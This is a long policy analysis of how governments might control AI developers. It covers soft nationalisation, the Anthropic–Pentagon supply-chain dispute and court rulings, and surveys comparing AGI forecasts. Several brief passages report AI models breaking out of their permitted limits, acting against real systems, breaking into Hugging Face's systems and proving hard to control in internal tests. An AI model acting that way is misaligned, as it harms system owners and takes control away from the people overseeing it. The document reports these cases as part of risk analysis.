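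The Manhattan Project's greatest strength was building enormous plants that no company would have built alone. That strength would be less useful for AI, because companies have already built the data centres. A government could still use several laboratories' computers for one goal, but this would mean reorganising an existing industry instead of creating one as Groves did. His methods would also be risky for AI. Skipping the pilot stage left the Manhattan Project with broken plants that took time and money to fix, but skipping the tests on a powerful AI model could do harm far outside the project.

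The genome race showed that a public project can keep private ones in check without beating them, as long as it is good enough to be a real alternative. A public AI model could do the same for researchers who can't afford the companies' prices. But Celera, the private project, could build on free public data, while a government AI project would start behind companies that keep their methods secret. Publishing a genome is also fairly safe, unlike publishing the weights of a model that can break into networks.

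NASA's contracts are the most encouraging precedent for buying AI from companies, and they fit the workshop's preference for contractors over state laboratories. They worked because NASA could specify exactly what it wanted and check whether the cargo arrived, and because it employed engineers who understood rockets. A government could buy an AI system for translating intercepts on similar terms. Paying for safety by milestone is harder, for the reasons Hart and colleagues gave about contracts, and the government has few people who could tell whether a developer had met a safety milestone.

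### Whether the government should lead

The 34% and the record of past projects don't show whether a government-led project would be a good idea. Many of the workshop's reasons are political (lobbying, pro-market principles and Congress's reluctance to spend) and could stop a good project as easily as a bad one. The 78% for megaprojects and the 23% for past AI are likewise not reasons to favor or oppose a government-led project.

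People nonetheless use forecasts as arguments. If a government project is coming anyway, it seems sensible to help design it, and Aschenbrenner's essay is persuasive partly because of this reasoning. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that overconfident predictions could be self-fulfilling, for example by leading other countries to start their own projects. They advise preparing for both outcomes and favour work that would be useful whether or not a government project happens, such as protecting model weights.

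The events that make a government-led project more likely may also make it less wise. Five participants thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build AIR-10 if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, and one thought a sudden disaster could lead to nationalisation. A project that began in such a crisis would have little time to set up a safety board, vet its staff or agree terms with allies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving development where it is.

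## How governments gain control without ownership

By 2024, some AI governance researchers were arguing that soft nationalisation, in which state control over AI companies grows while they stay private, was more likely than a new Manhattan Project.

They reasoned that Washington would want more say over American developers as AI became more important to national security. But it probably wouldn't nationalise the companies except as a last resort, because officials credit private competition for America's lead, several of the owners are among the largest corporations in the world, and cheaper tools can meet most security needs. Each tool also has milder and stricter versions. For example, the government might begin by asking for reports on training, later require approval for large training runs, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban training.

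The Cairo Review predicts a similar escalation in three stages. Officials would first seek visibility through measures such as model evaluations and incident reports. They would then require permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, they would bring companies into classified development at secure sites, with government priority for chips and power. They would consider a takeover only if all this failed, or after a crisis.

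### The legal tools

American law offers several ways to put pressure on a developer, though Congress wrote none of these laws with frontier AI in mind.

| Tool | What it allows | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Refusing to buy unless the supplier accepts certain conditions | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | Binds only companies that want the business |
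| Supply-chain-risk designation | Excluding a product from sensitive systems, including contractors' work on them | A 2010 defence law and a 2018 procurement law | Must address a risk to those systems |
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept government orders and fill them first | A 1950 law | Cannot force anyone to work for the company |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Does not cover Americans' use at home |
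| Equity stake | Sharing in profits, and sometimes voting or vetoing decisions | Usually an agreement with the company | The company can refuse |
| Outright taking | Seizing a company or its assets | An act of Congress, within the Fifth Amendment | The government must pay fair compensation |

The Defense Production Act looks like the strongest of these short of seizure. The Biden administration used it in 2023 only to require reports from developers, but its main purpose is to put defence orders ahead of others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are ordinary terms, and that a model without them is a product it doesn't sell. The government could reply that a supplier's policy preferences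 shouldn't override national defence, and it is unclear who would win.

Export controls let the government restrict where a company sends its models, but not what it trains. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The government later used an export-control order to temporarily restrict Fable 5. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so a strict order could disrupt a developer's own research.

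Taking over an AI company outright would be very expensive. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion, nearly a year of US defence spending. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Taking only a copy of the weights might cost less, but trade secrets can count as property, so the company could still claim compensation.

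### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

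In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions.

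On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. These threats contradict each other, because Claude cannot be both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and so important that the Pentagon must force Anthropic to supply it.

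Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

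The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the ban still caused alarm. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with their worries, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, the result was that civilian agencies could use Claude, and defence contractors could use it for anything except Pentagon work.

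The final rulings also had different outcomes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 defence law | The 2018 procurement law |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, even with good motives |
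| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Judge Lin stressed that a model doesn't change once deployed and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. The appeals court's majority answered that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Both points are correct, but the majority's point applies to every AI supplier. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other suppliers in its refusal and its public criticism.

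The Pentagon had also been careless about procedure. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was running the contract talks. It was also supposed to tell Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, but Judge Lin found no such explanation in the record. The appeals court, reviewing the other designation, treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since been able to respond.

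Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. If the ruling stands, the 2018 law gives the Pentagon much more power than procurement alone, because the Pentagon can not only stop buying a product but also make other companies stop using it in their defence work.

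On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

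Winning in court might not bring the Pentagon's work back to Anthropic. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Even Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

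Competition among developers made this possible. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. So one company's ethical limits constrain the military only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives or its competitors insist on the same limits. Anthropic's Mythos may have been clearly better. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it in April, weeks after Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a security risk.

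### Public stakes in AI companies

The proposals for public shareholdings began more amicably. Tech Times reports that Sam Altman first suggested the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025. OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. The company would donate shares to the fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Trump's remark on 5 June about taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI brought the idea to public attention. Altman later suggested a 5% stake, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50%.

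OpenAI was the only one of the three known to favour a deal. R Street cites reports that officials had also approached Anthropic, but someone familiar with the matter told reporters that the company was not in talks. In early July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) still described discussions but no agreement.

Stan pointed out in June that there was also no legal mechanism for such stakes. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 largely by converting grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. AI developers have no comparable grants, so a stake would probably require a donation, a purchase or a new law.

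The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its control. The U.S. government agreed to be a passive shareholder in Intel, with no board seat, and to vote with the board on most matters. But its single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some plant closures and the relocation of the headquarters. A similar share in OpenAI could let officials veto any release.

Supporters argue that the public deserves a return because decades of publicly funded research helped make these models possible. Critics see a conflict of interest when a government regulates companies it partly owns. At OpenAI's June valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the public fund $4.25 billion. Officials considering delaying a release over safety concerns would know this. A fund with independent managers and no access to regulators could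 reduce the conflict, though the president would still benefit politically from a rising share price.

### How the prediction has held up

The researchers who predicted soft nationalisation correctly expected the United States to use several tools before considering a takeover. National security was also the reason for much of this intervention, especially after Anthropic announced Mythos. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

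But control has not grown steadily. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, his administration dropped the rule on exporting weights, and his own order of June 2026 ruled out licensing. The prediction also assumed that the government would restrict how people use AI. In the Pentagon dispute, a company restricted the government's use of AI, and the government used its strongest tool to push the company out of defence work.

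Officials also didn't follow much of a plan. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted them to the suspected weakness in Fable 5, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become informal regulators, since nearly every developer needs their computers. If so, a government could influence several developers at once by pressuring one or two cloud companies.

### State steering in China

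The Chinese government has more of these tools and fewer legal obstacles to using them. Companies must register many generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public, which gives officials a chance to demand changes. The state can allocate scarce computing power to companies that fit its plans, and state-owned enterprises are important customers and partners. Communist Party organisations inside private companies and "administrative guidance" let officials tell companies what they want without issuing a formal order. The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

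Beijing already has so much influence over developers that it would gain little from owning them, and The Cairo Review argues that it could lose a lot. The best Chinese companies rely on open research networks, commercial customers, the freedom to experiment and young engineers who can leave. A nationalised developer might get all the state's chips and still fall behind because its best people had left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials. Chinese policy documents emphasise recruitment, better pay and movement between companies and research institutes, so officials seem to understand that they can't order a company to be inventive. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the party's support for private business.

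This doesn't make Chinese developers independent. Official policy gives the state final authority over military AI, whoever owns the company. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer refusing the army's terms, criticising it in the press and winning in court. American officials have fewer informal ways to settle such a dispute, so they may turn to drastic measures sooner. In that respect, nationalisation could be more tempting in Washington than in Beijing, even though it would be much harder to carry out there.

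### A stable middle course?

The Cairo Review predicts that American AI will end up like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, heavy dependence on the state and government priority in a crisis. This arrangement could last because it suits both sides. The government gets most of the access it wants without years of litigation over compensation, and the companies keep their profits. The arrangement also leaves someone outside the government who can refuse its demands. Anthropic, for example, kept its two limits and took the Pentagon to court, which the head of a government laboratory could hardly have done.

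One objection is that partial control gives the state power without responsibility. Nobody had clear authority over the restriction on Fable 5, so it was unclear who should answer for it. If a government laboratory releases a dangerous model, voters know whom to blame. But if a company releases one after a month of voluntary government testing, the company can point to the tests and officials can say they had no power to stop the release.

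Free-market critics such as Adam Thierer worry more that officials would shield existing companies from competition. R Street quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. The administration took stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within about a year.

The objection about responsibility has better evidence so far. Judge Lin found that officials had punished a company for its opinions without a credible security reason, and those officials faced few consequences. The objection about protection is mostly a fear about the future. The Pentagon's campaign took business away from one of the strongest developers and opened it to competitors, though a deal on public stakes could change the government's incentives.

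The courts restrained the government, but slowly. Judge Lin's first order came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and the appeals court took almost seven months to rule on the designation it was reviewing. Anthropic could wait because it had plenty of other customers. A developer that earned most of its money from the Pentagon might have given in by the deadline. If AI companies become more like defence contractors, they will find it harder to refuse government demands, and private ownership will do less to limit the state's power.

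## How the forecasts of officials, experts and developers compare

How soon a government uses its powers over AI companies depends partly on what its officials expect AI to do. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, a group of American national security practitioners expected AGI around 2032, while a large panel of AI researchers, economists and policy experts expected it in 2050. The practitioners' forecast is only a few years later than those of some heads of AI companies, although officials are commonly assumed to think human-level AI is decades away. Part of the 18-year gap between the two surveys comes from their different definitions of AGI and different ways of choosing respondents.

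### National security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of this group had been in the Defense Department, about a third each in the State Department and the Executive Office of the President, and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. Some had been under secretaries or generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

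IST defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median for the step from AGI-like systems to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought that step would never happen.

They were much less sure about control. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but a quarter of respondents said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more. Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, which a median of 33% does not support. The question also doesn't specify how serious the loss of control has to be. On a loose reading, it has already happened, since developers disclosed several cases in July and August 2026 in which a model broke out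 of its permitted limits and acted against real systems.

IST emphasises that 61% of respondents rated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. However, only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The 61% also includes 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, so 45% gave an estimate clearly above their own limit.

Respondents rated testing as the most effective protection against catastrophe, with 74% giving it four or five out of five, but many wrote in comments that the government had no independent means of testing frontier models and had to take the companies' claims on trust. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace.

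On the choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is less cautious, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

These respondents may not be typical of officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may include too many people who already think AI is important. IST recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

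The written answers suggest the same thing. When IST asked what the national security community most misunderstood about AI, respondents most often said that the community underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another complained that colleagues "think they have time to act, react, and plan." If these respondents are right, most officials expect slower progress than the survey's median. A few respondents saw errors in both directions, saying that leaders also expect too much of current AI and forget how hard it is to fit into military equipment.

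Foreign policy experts have little faith in institutions either. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that only 5% expect domestic bodies such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. More than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

### A panel of experts

The largest regular survey of AI expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts include much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The August and September 2025 survey included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank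 researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Forecasts hardly differed between professions. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between pairs of professions on questions about AI progress, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. But individual experts disagreed a great deal. When the institute asked for the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics), a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

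This is some evidence that economists and engineers have similar expectations of AI, but it is weak evidence about governments and frontier developers. The policy experts come from places like RAND and Brookings, and they may influence officials without thinking as officials do. The industry group is also broad. When the panel began, only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a real difference between the staff of those companies and everyone else could easily go unnoticed.

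The panel's forecasts differed sharply from those of the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues summarize the company heads as predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI, using a demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%,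 with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the experts' overall forecast. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. Combining medians in this way is approximate, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" somewhat overstates the forecast.

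The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly in both groups, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

### The disputed 23%

The LEAP panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The original version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble this scenario. People soon wrongly quoted the figure as the chance of superhuman AI by 2030.

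Readers pointed out that panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, which is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower. Another sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although the first is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote.

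"Best match" is also a weaker standard than a full match. A world with superhuman programmers but clumsy robots might be closest to the rapid scenario without matching all of it.

The institute accepted the criticism in November 2025 and changed the wording. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The spring 2026 question on AGI avoids the main problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though panellists are still predicting one another's opinions.

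### Economists and official growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios but asked each person directly how likely each one was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

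The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The comparison is useful because the agencies' baselines are official, whereas IST's respondents spoke only for themselves. A gap of half a percentage point is large for a growth forecast, but far from the upheaval that some company heads predict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Even when told to assume rapid AI progress, the experts forecast growth of only around 4% and about 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050.

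Karger and colleagues again found much more disagreement within groups than between them. They also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. So an official and a developer could agree on a date for AGI and still disagree about how urgently to prepare for it.

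### Dated predictions

Surveys combine many people's forecasts, but a few individuals have a lot of influence over what governments hear. The table gives some of these individuals' best-known predictions and how each stood in early December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI would probably surpass "any single human by the end of 2025" | Wrong |
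| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" during President Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission), May 2025 | AI would approach human reasoning "already next year" | Too vague to score |
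| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | Something like AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Open until 2035 |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Open |

Musk's prediction was wrong by a wide margin. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In April 2026, almost four months after Musk's date, the longest tasks that AI completed 80% of the time took an expert an hour and a half.

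OpenAI met Altman's goal of an AI research intern on time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported the goal, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached it by early September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

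This success is limited evidence about the longer forecasts. Altman was predicting his own company's product 11 months ahead, so the statement was as much a plan as a forecast. His March 2028 deadline will be harder to meet, because the system will have to do much more of the work that people still do.

Officials have made fewer dated predictions, and theirs are harder to score. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, discussed AGI with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025. Klein described it as arriving within two to three years, and Buchanan said his team had been laying the foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) lists the definitions used in the conversation, which ranged from "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems".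 Existing systems arguably already met the second definition.

In August 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks took nearly the opposite view. He argued that the predicted rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, wasn't happening, because the leading models were performing at similar levels. Two administrations therefore gave the public very different impressions of AI's future in the same year.

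Von der Leyen's remark caused the biggest public argument. She told a budget conference that the European Union had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year," according to The National (2025). The remark was based partly on statements by company heads such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 scientists had asked her to withdraw it, and Shrishak and Birhane (2025) later counted more than 200 signatures. Critics could also cite a survey of 475 AI researchers, quoted by Salvaggio, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

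The remark looks more accurate than its critics probably expected, given what OpenAI's agents could do by the following summer. But "approach" and "human reasoning" are so vague that almost any result in 2026 could count for or against it. The scientists' objection to her sources also stands whether or not the forecast was right, because a public body that repeats company heads' expectations adds no evidence of its own.

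### How accurate the experts have been

Unlike company heads, who tend to predict AI progress too early, experts have mostly predicted it too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions from 2022 about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively to the scores that models later achieved. Superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitics, did worse, assigning 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

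LEAP's forecasts have followed the same pattern. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have made a large difference. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability on METR's measure by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

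Some groups have been too cautious, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who answered an open online survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks. They underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public interest in AI.

Whether these errors should change the panel's date for AGI depends on why a forecaster's date is late. Epoch AI points out that a person could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put human-level AI decades away, because benchmarks may be a poor guide to useful work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, holds a view close to this, so a new record score on a benchmark gives him little reason to change his date. But in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. People who link the two in this way have a reason to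 move their dates earlier, though the errors don't show by how many years.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

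### Putting the groups side by side

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a Metaculus question about a weak form of general AI and the AI Futures Project, a small group known for early dates. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up an automated coder, though the system need not be able to do other jobs. But LEAP's superforecasters, who also have long forecasting records, give a median of 2047 for AGI.

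| Group | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | First general AI, by the site's own tests | 2030 |
| IST's practitioners, 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

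The definitions probably explain a good part of the difference. A system could have human-level knowledge in every field but fall short of LEAP's standard for years because it costs too much or fails at some tasks in a few occupations. Company heads use their own definitions. Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, which a trading program might do without being able to do a secretary's job.

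Differing definitions also make it hard to track opinion over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that AI researchers' forecasts have moved steadily earlier since a 2016 survey, in which they gave roughly even odds of human-level AI by mid-century. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 is for a much stricter milestone, so its similarity to the 2016 result doesn't mean that opinion has stayed the same.

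IST's practitioners expect AGI sooner than LEAP's expert panel does, but they don't seem more worried about catastrophe. About a quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5%. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, but LEAP defined a catastrophe as killing more than a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people as IST's threshold. If the practitioners saw AI as equally dangerous, they should have given much higher figures for the smaller disaster.

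The clearest gap in this evidence is between the forecasts of a few company heads and those of LEAP's experts. It is unclear whether the companies' employees also differ from the experts, because the surveys include so few people from frontier developers, and company heads have investors to persuade, so their forecasts may not reflect their employees' views. The gap between those employees and serving officials is harder still to measure, since none of these surveys asked both groups the same question. For the many officials who don't work on AI, the main evidence is second-hand and comes from what IST's respondents say about their colleagues.

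## Why officials and developers see different evidence

Even if a survey asked officials and developers the same questions, they would answer from different evidence. A developer's staff work every day with models that nobody outside the company has tried. Officials read intelligence that most developers never see, and they have to track things, such as unemployment, that matter much less to someone training a model.

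### Models that only the developer has used

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but outsiders have seen some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

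Gaps of this kind have occurred before. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

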